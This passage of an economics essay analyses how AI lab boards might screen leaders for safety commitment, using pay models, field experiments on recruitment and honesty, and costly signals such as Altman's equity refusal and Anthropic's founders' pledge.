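| 600 | 900 | 600 | 1,000 | Everyone | 20% |
| 300 | 600 | 300 | 700 | Committed and power-driven | 67% |
| 150 | 450 | 150 | 550 | Power-driven only | 0% |
| 50 | 350 | 50 | 450 | Nobody | n/a |

At a salary of $300,000, the money-driven candidates drop out, leaving 20 committed and 10 power-driven candidates out of every original 100. The board's chance of getting a committed leader rises from one in five to two in three, but the power-driven share also rises, from 10 per cent to a third. The board has learned nothing about which of the remaining candidates want power, because the pay cut leaves the ratio of committed to power-driven candidates unchanged at two to one.

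If the board cuts the salary again, to $150,000, it loses every committed candidate and keeps the power-driven ones, because the power is worth more to those who want it than the mission is to those who care about it. If the mission were worth more, a low enough salary would drive away the power-driven candidates first. A board has no obvious way to find out which is true of its own candidates.

Low pay can leave the public worse off even at $300,000. Suppose a committed leader does no harm, a money-driven leader does one unit, and a power-driven leader does k units. Expected harm is k/3 at the low salary and 0.7 + 0.1k at the high one, so the low salary is worse if a power-driven leader would do more than three times as much harm as a money-driven one. This is plausible at an AI lab because a board can offer a money-driven leader a bonus to delay a model, but may have nothing to offer someone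 who wants control of the most powerful AI in the world. A power-driven leader may also try to weaken the board.

### Reducing the power that comes with the post

One reply is to keep the low salary and make the post less powerful. The board could keep the right to choose the leader's successor, refuse the leader extra votes, and appoint the head of safety. At a salary of $300,000 a year, a power-driven candidate would turn down the job if they valued its power at less than $200,000.

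But a committed leader also wants some of these powers, to protect the mission. If the board weakens the post so much that she values the mission at only $150,000 a year, the job is worth $450,000 to her and she refuses it too. The board should therefore try to remove the powers that a careful person can do without. A leader who cannot release a model on her own has lost a good deal of power, but she can still prevent a disaster if she can delay a release on her own.

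Shared leadership can work this way. Suppose two chief executives must both agree to release a model, but either can delay it alone. If sharing power halves its value to $200,000, a salary of $290,000 makes the job worth $490,000 to a power-driven candidate, who refuses it. A committed candidate accepts as long as she still values the mission at more than $210,000.

Sharing also gives some protection if power-driven people apply anyway. If a third of the applicants are power-driven and the board picks one leader at random, the chance of a power-driven leader is one in three. If it picks two independently, the chance that both are power-driven is one in nine, and otherwise at least one committed leader can stop a dangerous release. This protection shrinks if the leaders choose each other. Anthropic's seven co-founders share their voting power, but they started the company as a group, so they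 were not chosen independently. Two leaders may also quarrel, or delay decisions because neither is clearly responsible.

Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Altman told the court he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they objected to any one person controlling AGI. OpenAI nevertheless has a single chief executive.

A term limit deters a power-driven candidate only if most of the power comes late. If the power is worth $400,000 in every year of the job, the candidate gains by taking the job for four years just as they would for ten. Suppose instead that it is worth $100,000 a year for the first four years, while the lab is still catching up, and $600,000 a year for the next six. Over ten years that averages $400,000 a year, and the candidate accepts. With a four-year limit, the power and a $300,000 salary are together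 worth only $400,000 a year, and the candidate refuses. A committed leader might also refuse if she expects the decisions that matter most for safety to come after her term ends.

A term limit does little if the leader can replace the directors who are supposed to enforce it. Altman testified that Musk's SpaceX was an example of a successful company whose founders had made their control permanent, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). He also recalled the co-founders asking Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while controlling it. By Altman's account, Musk had not thought about it much and said he might pass control to his children.

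None of these measures screens a founder who is already in charge.

### What Altman's pay reveals

Altman's case shows how differently people can read a low salary. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked him whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said, "I'm doing this because I love it."

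Some listeners took this as evidence of good motives. The Caffeinated Code, a small newsletter, wrote that it "implies his genuine passion" for the job. That may be right, but someone who loved the influence, or the excitement of building AGI, could have given the same answer.

Altman now thinks that turning down equity was a mistake. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that, in an interview Vanity Fair published in October 2026, he called the decision a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people do not think about the world that way. The interviewer, Mark Guiducci, asked whether he did the job for power. Altman said that this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted to have the most interesting and most impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. His answer is consistent with wanting power, but also with wanting to do a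 great deal of good. Guiducci's question follows naturally from the low pay, because observers who rule out money look for another motive. Those who suspect power may trust a leader less than if he had taken the shares.

Altman's low pay does not even rule out that money once motivated him. He told Vanity Fair that it used to motivate him a great deal, but that there is no more "stuff" he wants. His wealth comes mostly from outside OpenAI, including stakes in Reddit, Stripe and the fusion company Helion, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. A salary that would deter an ordinary candidate hardly matters to someone that rich. If a candidate values each extra dollar at ten cents, a $200,000 pay cut feels like $20,000, and even a slight taste for power is enough to make up for it.

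Altman gave up much more by refusing equity than by taking a low salary. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took equity, and his stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in November, where the two appeared together, Brockman said that he had urged Altman to take some too. "I should have listened to Greg," Altman said. But Altman made the choice while the company was still setting up its ownership structure, when nobody could know that the shares would be worth so much. He also chose his own terms, rather than accepting terms a board had set to screen out greedy candidates, so his refusal is better judged as a possible costly signal than as the result of a pay policy.

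Sam Altman's direct financial interest in OpenAI remains very small. Fortune put his salary at $76,001 a year in August 2025, and NDTV Profit still gives about $76,000. He told Vanity Fair that he has no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. His outside investments may matter more, because a leader with no shares in a company can still gain if it does business with a firm he partly owns. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects this to bring closer scrutiny of possible conflicts between those investments and the company's business.

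At the summit Altman also defended his record, saying he had shown "absolute commitment to the pain and suffering of running this company". Few would deny that he has worked hard for OpenAI. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, his hard work suggests a high θ for the company's success, but a board worried about safety would still need to know what he counts as success.

Having no equity does reduce the money Altman would lose by being cautious, whatever his motives. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. A chief executive with 1 per cent of the shares would hold $12.5 billion, and would lose $250 million if a delay cut the company's value by 2 per cent. Brockman would lose about $600 million on a $30 billion stake from the same drop. Altman would lose almost nothing on shares. When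 Guiducci asked Altman what would happen if the stock fell because OpenAI missed its profit targets, he answered, "Then it falls." But he would still bear any loss of influence from the delay, which his lack of shares does nothing to reduce.

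## Evidence on who applies for mission-driven posts

The case for low pay implies that if an employer advertises the same job at two salaries, the higher one should attract people who care less about the work. Economists have tested this and run related experiments on career prospects and honesty, mostly with students and applicants for front-line jobs in health and community work. None of the experiments below recruited chief executives, so their implications for AI labs are indirect.

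### Does higher pay drive away the public-spirited?

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 people to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The recruits would find out which public services a community lacked and report to the federal government. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive as an experiment. A random draw decided which salary each of 106 recruitment sites advertised. Of these, 65 offered 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, and 41 offered 3,750. The 2,254 people who turned up sat a three-hour exam on their intelligence, personality and motives.

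The higher salary attracted abler people. Applicants at the high-wage sites had earned 819 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than applicants at the low-wage sites, who averaged about 3,480, and they did better on a reasoning test. They also scored 0.092 higher on an index of public service motivation, which measures agreement with statements about topics such as civic duty, compassion and self-sacrifice. The index had a standard deviation of 0.72 across all applicants. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random applicant from a high-wage site would outscore a random applicant from a low-wage site only about 54 per cent of the time.

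This is better evidence that higher pay did no great harm than that it did any good. The standard error was 0.046, so the gain is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and the evidence for it is weaker after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The index also relies on applicants' descriptions of themselves. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that applicants signed an honour code and that the pattern of answers does not suggest exaggeration. Still, the higher salary attracted cleverer people, who may be better at guessing what a government employer wants to hear.

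The other measures gave mixed results. At the low-wage sites, 60.5 per cent of applicants said they had done charity work in the past year, and the share was 9.6 percentage points lower at the high-wage sites. The share who had volunteered was about the same at both. Applicants at both were also equally generous when asked how much of 50 pesos they would give a stranger, but the money was imaginary. Two tests of integrity found no difference either.

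Dal Bó and colleagues explain how higher pay could attract people who are more capable and more public-spirited. In their model, people apply if the wage plus the value they place on public service is more than they expect to earn elsewhere. If public spirit is unrelated to outside earnings, raising the wage lowers the average public spirit of applicants, which is the argument for low pay. The effect can reverse if public-spirited people have better outside offers.

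Suppose a committed candidate values a lab's mission at $300,000 a year and could earn $900,000 elsewhere, while an uncommitted one gives the mission no value and could earn $500,000. The committed candidate will take any salary above $600,000, and the uncommitted one any salary above $500,000. A salary of $550,000 therefore attracts only the uncommitted candidate, and $650,000 attracts both. The lower salary deters the committed candidate because she could earn $400,000 more elsewhere than the uncommitted one could, and she values the mission at only $300,000. Such cases may be uncommon at AI labs, since rivals have no obvious reason to pay extra for caution.

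Unlike the Mexican experiment, one in Uganda found that higher advertised pay made the people who most wanted to help others less likely to apply. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) studied the recruitment of village health promoters by BRAC, a large development organisation. Deserranno varied how much the job appeared to pay. According to BRAC University's summary, one part of the study tested how this changed 6,845 women's view of the job, and another followed 4,863 potential applicants. Higher advertised earnings attracted 36 per cent more applicants and made vacancies easier to fill, but people thought the better-paid job did less good for the community. Discouraging the most socially motivated people hurt BRAC, because such recruits stayed longer and performed better.

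Here the salary changed what applicants believed about the job. Suppose a committed candidate could earn $500,000 elsewhere. If a lab offers her $300,000 and she values its mission at another $300,000, the post is worth $600,000 to her and she accepts. If the lab offered $390,000 instead, she might assume it was an ordinary company and value its mission at only $100,000. The post would then be worth $490,000 to her, less than she could earn elsewhere, so she would turn it down.

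This effect should be strongest when applicants know little about the employer. Mexicans applying to a government programme may not have needed to infer its purpose from the salary. Candidates to run a well-known AI lab would also have plenty of other evidence about its purpose, so high pay alone would probably not put them off. It is more likely to put off candidates for a new, unknown lab.

### The applicants and the person who gets the job

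A board appoints one person, so the average applicant matters less to it than the best one it can identify. An experiment in Zambia shows how different the two can be. The Ministry of Health was recruiting community health assistants, a new post. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, an early version of the study, reports that the recruitment materials stressed benefits to the community in the control districts and career opportunities in the others. The sample was 1,585 applicants in 48 districts, according to *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia*, a summary by IPA, the research organisation that ran the experiment.

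In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) found that the career message attracted applicants who were less prosocial, meaning less inclined to help others, but only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants it attracted were just as prosocial as the talented people who would have applied anyway, and they got the jobs. In an earlier version of the paper, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016) report that health workers recruited with the career message made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight children in their areas fell by 5 percentage points.

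A recruiter can make better hires from a pool in which a smaller share of applicants is committed. Suppose a community message attracts ten committed applicants, two of them talented. A career message attracts the same ten, plus two more who are talented and committed and eight who are neither. The committed share falls from 100 to 60 per cent, but a recruiter who can recognise talent has four talented and committed candidates to choose from instead of two.

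The example depends on the two extra talented applicants being committed. If they want power instead, half of the talented candidates are uncommitted, and a board that can see talent but not commitment has an even chance of choosing an uncommitted one. Attracting these ambitious applicants would then have made the board's problem worse.

Ambition may also have worked well in Zambia because health workers who wanted promotion had good reason to visit more households. The leader of an AI lab builds a reputation partly on successful launches and rising revenue, which outsiders can see much more easily than an accident that did not happen. Career ambition could therefore make a lab leader less cautious.

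Changing the recruitment message does not always have much effect. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* compared recruitment, financial incentives and community monitoring as ways to improve public health services in Sierra Leone. Financial incentives and monitoring made a difference, but recruitment had little effect.

### What a dishonest person could gain

Two studies of whether honest people choose public service found opposite results. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that students in India who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs, while those who behaved more generously were less likely to want them. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) used a survey experiment in Denmark and found that more honest people strongly preferred public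 service.

Researchers often measure cheating with dice. A participant rolls in private, reports the number, and earns more for a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether any single report is a lie, but honest rolls average 3.5, and an honest person's average across forty rolls will almost always fall between 2.7 and 4.3. Someone who reports an average of 5 has almost certainly cheated. Hanna and Wang found that civil servants who cheated on their dice task were more likely to behave corruptly at work.

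The results most likely differ because a dishonest official has more to gain in India than in Denmark, which has very little corruption. Barfort and colleagues found that dishonest Danes cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. The American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) suggests that lower public pay may partly explain this. Where officials can take bribes, low official pay need not deter someone who expects to take them.

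The table illustrates this with invented figures, in thousands of dollars a year. Everyone could earn 100 in a private job. The honest person gets less satisfaction from serving in a corrupt office than in a clean one.

| Setting | Person | Official pay | Bribes | Value of serving | Worth of the public job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little corruption | Honest | 90 | 0 | 15 | 105 | Public |
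| Little corruption | Dishonest | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | Private |
| Much corruption | Honest | 90 | 0 | 5 | 95 | Private |
| Much corruption | Dishonest | 90 | 30 | 0 | 120 | Public |

If the corrupt government cuts official pay to 75, the dishonest person still applies, because the job is worth 105 to them. The honest person, who was already staying away, has even less reason to apply. To deter the dishonest person at the original salary, the government would have to reduce expected bribes below 10.

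At an AI lab, the leader's private reward is power rather than bribes, and the leader can gain it without breaking a law. Limiting what the leader can do alone reduces that reward, much as making bribes harder to take does for a corrupt official.

This explanation fits the two results, but neither study varied how much a dishonest official could gain. India and Denmark differ in many other ways, including how secure and respected government jobs are. Both studies also rely on stated preferences, which may not match the jobs people eventually take.

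Hanna and Wang also found that choosing the most able applicants would not change the average propensity for corruption. In Zambia, recruiters could select for talent without losing prosocial people, but in India ability did not predict honesty. A board that picks its most capable finalist may therefore not have improved its chance of picking Ames over Boyd.

### Does a shared mission make people work harder?

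In Besley and Ghatak's model, caring about the mission raises effort as much as a bonus of the same value. This is difficult to test in ordinary workplaces because people choose where to work, so an enthusiastic charity worker might work hard anywhere. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by recording people's preferences and then randomly assigning them to organisations with clear missions. People assigned to a political candidate they opposed did 43 per cent less work than those assigned to the candidate they preferred, according to a summary by IZA, a labour economics institute.

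Paying for performance narrowed the gap considerably, because it raised effort mostly among people working for the side they opposed. This is useful for an employer who needs envelopes filled or calls made. But a board that pays its leader large bonuses may see the same output from a believer and an opponent, and so learn less about which one it has. The difference would show when the leader had to make a decision the bonus did not cover.

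*Incentives for Motivated Agents* (Gerhards, 2013) tested the model on people who had already chosen a mission. Gerhards invited all 160 full-time employees of the German branch of a humanitarian organisation, and 42 took part online. Each chose an effort level e from 1 to 15 and received a piece rate of 1, 5 or 10 points per unit of effort. Effort cost e²/2 points, so someone who cared only about their own earnings would set e equal to the piece rate. Each unit also generated a donation of 20 points, either to the participant's favourite aid project or to a local theatre.

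Participants chose more effort for the aid project than for the theatre at every piece rate, which supports the model. But the gap shrank as the piece rate rose, whereas the model predicts a constant gap. Gerhards suggests that large payments crowded out some of the motivation. The 15-unit limit on effort may also have contributed, because participants could add up to 14 units to the self-interested choice of 1 at the lowest piece rate, but only 5 to the self-interested choice of 10 at the highest.

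In Gerhards's experiment, students playing employers offered higher piece rates to people who already cared about the project, though they could have offered them lower ones. Gerhards thinks the students wanted to support the employees' mission. If boards behave the same way, a board that shares its leader's mission may pay her more than it needs to, and her pay will be weak evidence of how committed she is.

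Other experiments have had mixed results on whether an assigned mission motivates people at all. Gerhards got similar results when she repeated her experiment with students who had not chosen humanitarian work. But she also describes a 2012 study by Fehrler and Kosfeld in which students did not work harder when their work generated donations to a charity of their choice. When Fehrler and Kosfeld let people choose between contracts, those who chose the charitable one at a cost to themselves put in more effort. A field experiment, *Do agents care for the mission of their job*, similarly found that a worthy mission alone improved the work of only a small group, while letting people choose the mission-oriented job clearly raised performance.

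Some of these differences may come from the payments. Gerhards notes that Fehrler and Kosfeld's employers offered a fixed wage as well as a piece rate and dealt with the same workers over ten rounds, so money and reputation may have outweighed the mission's effect. In her own study, each pair interacted only once.

A leader's effort may also depend on whether she thinks the board is sincere about the mission. In *What drives motivated agents*, people worked harder mostly when the principal shared their mission, and supporting the right cause mattered less on its own. A committed leader whose directors talk about safety but press for earlier releases might therefore lose motivation or leave.

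Leaders can also work hard on an early launch, so the more useful finding from these experiments for a safety-minded board is that people who give something up to choose a mission differ from people who just happen to work for one.

### Appeals to people who might hold power

Most of these jobs involve little power. The experiment closest to choosing a leader is in *Good Politicians*, where Gulzar and Khan (2025) asked ordinary people in Pakistan to consider running for political office and varied how they described the post. One version emphasised the chance to help others, and another the personal returns, such as respect and status. The study covered about 9,310 men in 192 villages, according to *Motivating Citizens to Seek Political Office in Pakistan*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such experiments.

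The appeal to helping others made people more likely to run for office and to be elected. A year later, policy in the places that received the appeal was closer to what citizens wanted. The effects did not appear under every condition Gulzar and Khan tested. But the study measured what politicians did in office, which is much closer to what an AI lab's board wants to know than a questionnaire score.

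This finding is compatible with the one from Zambia, where the appeal to self-interest produced better workers, because the two kinds of self-interest were different. A Zambian health worker could hope to advance by doing the job well, and recruiters chose talented people from among the applicants. A politician, by contrast, can enjoy the status of office without adopting the policies that citizens want. An appeal to ambition is therefore most likely to work when ambitious people have to serve the mission to get ahead.

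A board could borrow the method by telling candidates that the leader will share decisions about releases, submit to outside testing and sometimes give up a lead over rivals, instead of promising them the chance to run the most powerful company in the world. This would probably have less effect at an AI lab than in a Pakistani village. Many villagers may never have thought of running for office, so a message could give them a reason to. Anyone on a shortlist to run OpenAI or Anthropic has thought about the power for years and will still have it in mind when the advertisement emphasises something else.

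The job description might have more influence on who applies for less prominent posts, such as head of safety testing or outside director, because candidates may not know what those jobs involve. It would also have more influence if the job matched it, since candidates who want power can ignore a message about service but not a rule that stops them from releasing a model on their own.

### From health workers to lab leaders

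The experiments measured civic duty, which is different from safety commitment. Applicants who score well on civic duty want to help people, but that desire might lead someone to release a medical AI model early because it could save lives. A board could not use a general test of kindness to learn how a leader weighs such benefits against a small chance of catastrophe.

The sums were also tiny. The Mexican applicants imagined giving away part of 50 pesos, about $5, while Ames's six-month delay costs her $50 million. Boyd would also give up $5 to look generous. Some measures of conduct are more convincing, especially the household visits in Zambia and the policies in Pakistan, because people had to keep up the behaviour at work. But doing a job well for a year does not show whether someone would give up a fortune or a position of power.

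Choosing the right person probably matters more for an AI lab's leader than for a health worker, because incentives work less well when nobody can measure the result. In Ghatak's formula, a bonus b has the effect of a bonus of b × (2q − 1), where q is the probability that the principal judges correctly whether a project succeeded. A Zambian supervisor can count household visits, so q is close to 1 and the bonus works at nearly full strength. If a lab's board judges correctly only 60 per cent of the time whether its leader made the company safer, a $10 million bonus motivates the leader only as much as a $2 million bonus would if the board were always right. The board's mistakes do not affect the leader's own motivation.

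The same poor measurement makes it hard for a board to learn whether its recruitment worked. BRAC could see that its most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better, but a lab appoints very few chief executives, and a record without disasters is weak evidence about any of them. Ghatak still lists how to measure motivation as an open question, so even a board that made many appointments would struggle to compare its appointees.

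Very strong motivation can also be a problem in a leader with wide discretion. Ghatak describes a manager who alone can see whether the mission or the business should come first in a given situation. A selfish manager always chooses the business and claims that the situation required it, while a manager who cares only about the mission always chooses the mission, even when the sacrifice achieves very little. At a lab, a leader who cares only about the mission might delay a harmless model and lose the money needed to test a dangerous one. A board would want someone who is committed but willing to release a model when the evidence supports it.

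The finding most likely to apply to AI lab leaders is that people respond to everything a post offers, including its status, its prospects and the opportunities to abuse it. That reasoning applies to jobs of any size, and more strongly to those with more power. The effect of salary alone is a much weaker guide, because it went in opposite directions in Mexico and Uganda, and because a third more or less pay would matter little to most people with a serious chance of running an AI lab.

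## Costly signals of commitment

A board can influence who applies by rewriting the job advertisement, and candidates can try to prove their commitment by voluntarily giving something up for safety. Such an act is a costly signal if a committed person would find the sacrifice worthwhile and an uncommitted person would not. Leaders and employees of AI labs have given away shares, held back products and made public promises, and some of these acts are much better evidence of commitment than others.

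### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how such signals can work. In a simple version of his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an ordinary worker is worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but each unit costs an ordinary worker 1 and a productive worker only 0.5, because productive people find studying easier.

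Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. An ordinary worker would gain 1 in pay and lose y, so he doesn't study if y is above 1. A productive worker would gain 1 and lose y/2, so she studies if y is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds of worker. For a board choosing a leader, the condition is

cost to the committed < value of being believed < cost to the uncommitted

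Political scientists apply the same reasoning to governments. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* gives the example of economic sanctions, which can show how much a country cares about an issue because imposing them also harms that country.

To signal commitment, an act has to cost a committed person less than it costs an uncommitted one. If Ames and Boyd each burned $6 million in front of the directors, both would lose the same amount, and the directors would learn only how much each wanted the job. Suppose instead that each spent two years running a small safety-testing nonprofit, giving up $6 million in pay and preventing $500 million of expected harm. Ames would give up at most 0.8 cents to prevent a dollar of harm, so she values the result at $4 million. Boyd would give up at most 0.1 cents, and so values it at $0.5 million. The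 two years therefore cost Ames a net $2 million and Boyd a net $5.5 million.

### When the prize is a trillion-dollar company

Whether the nonprofit work separates the candidates depends on how much they gain if the board believes them. The table shows each candidate's net gain from doing the work, in millions of dollars.

| Value of being believed | Ames's gain | Boyd's gain | Who does the work |
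|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4.5 | Neither |
| 4 | 2 | −1.5 | Ames |
| 1,000 | 998 | 994.5 | Both |

Control of a leading AI lab is closest to the bottom row. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic was worth around $1.5 trillion at the price of its first public share sale, counting employees' options and restricted shares. A tenth of 1 per cent of that is $1.5 billion, not counting the value of power or fame.

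With a prize of $1 billion, the work would have to cost more than $1,000.5 million in lost pay to deter Boyd, but less than $1,004 million to attract Ames. Few candidates have that much to give up, and no board could measure the cost so precisely. Uncertainty about getting the job helps only a little. If the work raised Boyd's chance of getting the job by one percentage point, it would be worth $10 million to him, and he would do it.

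The board could make the post less valuable to Boyd by limiting the leader's power, but it would have to limit that power severely to deter him. If a right to block releases halved the value of the post to Boyd, he would still do the nonprofit work to win the remaining $500 million. He could do less harm as leader, but the board still wouldn't know that he was Boyd.

A board can learn more from what people did when they had little to gain from it. An act ten years before a lab became valuable may reveal more than a larger sacrifice by someone already on the shortlist. The board should also judge the act by what the person expected to give up at the time. By that standard, Altman's refusal of equity was a smaller sacrifice than it looks now.

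### Four ways to make a signal costly

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner described four kinds of costly signal in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote it for policymakers who need to judge the intentions of governments and companies working on AI. Political scientists had studied such signals as a way for rival states to make their claims believable to one another. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that anyone known to have a reason to lie cannot credibly reveal what they privately know or want, and that this can lead to war between states.

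The table gives an example of each kind from the paper, and another that applies it to the leader of a lab.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from AI policy | Example for a lab leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only on breaking a promise | Public commitments to test models | A public promise to pause after a failed test |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Giving up shares |
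| Instalment costs | Over time, after making the commitment | Continued verification of AI systems | Holding back a finished model |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can earn them back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Safety research that also improves the product |

Reducible costs are weak evidence of commitment when the sender expects to earn them back. Boyd would gladly fund research that made his model easier to understand if customers would then pay more for the model.

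Tying one's hands looks like a more convincing signal, because it costs an honest leader nothing and costs a liar money if caught, but the liar may never have to pay. Suppose Ames and Boyd both promise to delay their main model for six months if it fails a safety test, and each model has a 10 per cent chance of failing. The delay would cost either of them $50 million. Ames would delay anyway, so the promise costs her nothing. Boyd values the lower risk at $10 million, so if his model failed, keeping his word would leave him $40 million worse off.

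If breaking the promise would cost Boyd $5 million in reputation, he breaks it, so making the promise has an expected cost to him of only $0.5 million. If breaking it would cost $100 million, he keeps it, at an expected cost of $4 million. The expected cost never exceeds $4 million, however large the penalty, so he will make the promise to get any job worth more than that to him. Neither penalty therefore helps identify which candidate is Boyd, but the $100 million penalty makes him delay the model and the $5 million penalty does not.

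### What the paper said about OpenAI and Anthropic

In their CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used two labs, including OpenAI, as a case study. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, setting out the model's risks and what the company had done about them. They thought the card had done little to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They warn that the many signals a company sends at once can contradict each other.

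Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. The paper classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost. It credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have encouraged.

The delay was good evidence of Anthropic's motives in some ways. Anthropic was small, and control of it was not yet worth a trillion dollars. But few people foresaw how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less than it did. The delay may also not have slowed anyone down. Some observers suspect that word of Claude's abilities reached OpenAI before ChatGPT came out and added to the pressure to release it. If so, the delay did less good than the paper implied, though it would still be evidence of Anthropic's motives.

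### The dispute between Altman and Toner

Toner was both an OpenAI director and a CSET researcher when the paper appeared. According to Futurism, summarising a New York Times report, Altman met her to discuss it and reprimanded her in an email. He said she had put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

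The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises a New Yorker article in which an unnamed source said that Altman then approached other directors one by one about replacing her. According to the source, the directors compared notes and found that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative, and he regarded the discussions as normal boardroom debate.

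Tasha McCauley, who was also on the board, testified about the episode at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman had falsely told another director that McCauley intended to remove Toner. Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle the dispute about Toner.

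Altman had some reason to object, since criticism from a director could hurt a company under investigation. But directors have information that outsiders lack. If directors cannot publicly compare their company's signals with a rival's, outsiders have to rely more on what the companies choose to publish about themselves.

### Turning down business

Anthropic has since held back products. In April 2026 it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, without releasing the model to the public. *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for broad release and instead gave access to selected technology partners, so they could strengthen their defences before other developers built similar models.

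Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, but it could recover some of the cost. The announcement publicised that it had an exceptionally powerful model, and the programme built ties with large technology companies. A lab that cared only about money might also restrict a dangerous model, because it could be blamed for a serious cyberattack.

According to The Straits Times, Anthropic also tells investors that it has chosen not to develop image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. That may be true, but because computing power is scarce, a firm could make the same choice just to concentrate on its main product.

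Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence. In 2026, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of its models, and Dario Amodei refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously kept for foreign adversaries, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic could not choose the size of this penalty or know it in advance. The refusal may have won the company some goodwill from staff and customers, but it was a risky way to seek goodwill.

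Even so, the dispute was about how customers may use an existing model. A leader could refuse to build autonomous weapons and still be unwilling to fall six months behind a rival, so a board should treat this as good evidence that a leader is principled but weaker evidence that they would accept delay.

### The 80 per cent pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their personal equity in the company to charity. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of them at the end of September 2026. Together they hold about 1.7 billion shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer price of $83, so the pledge covers up to $113 billion.

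Amodei's listed 245,259,100 shares were worth about $20.4 billion at that price. That overstates his stake because it includes some stock options and some shares he can vote but does not own. If he owned them all, the pledge would cost him $16.3 billion and leave him about $4.1 billion.

Few people have promised so much, but a dollar amount can exaggerate the sacrifice. Suppose someone values each dollar beyond their first $4 billion at a tenth of a cent, because they can already buy everything they want. Giving away $16.3 billion of that excess would then feel like losing about $16 million. They may also receive much in return, such as gratitude, invitations and influence over the causes they fund.

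The seven also made the same pledge, which makes it hard to tell whether some are more committed than others. Suppose five of them gave gladly and two would have preferred to keep the money. Either of those two might well have signed to avoid being the only founder of a safety-minded company to refuse. Economists call it pooling when different types act alike in this way. The pledge may reveal little about any one founder, even if it is good evidence about the group.

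Generosity is also different from safety commitment. A founder who cares about malaria has good reason to give away a fortune, and might want to release models quickly to earn more to give.

The pledge can still be useful as an incentive. Suppose the six-month delay described earlier would cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent. A leader with a $20.4 billion stake would lose $204 million if they kept all their shares, but only $41 million if they had pledged 80 per cent. Ames would pay up to $80 million for the delay so, leaving aside any loss of power, she would delay the model if she had made the pledge and release it if she had not. Boyd would pay only $10 million, so he would release it either way.

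This works less well if the leader cares about the charities. The same 1 per cent fall would cost the charities $163 million. If Ames minds each dollar they lose as much as 25 cents of her own, her loss rises by $41 million to about $81 million. That is just above her limit, so she releases the model after all. A donor could reduce this effect by giving the shares away early and letting the charity sell them, so that the charity no longer depends on the company's success.

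The kept portion also gains value as the company grows. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to WGCU. That day's rise added almost $700 million to the value of the remaining fifth of Amodei's listed holding. The founders together sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, for about $1.9 billion. How they use the proceeds will be an early test of the pledge, since promising shares is easier than handing over cash.

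### Votes for employees who give

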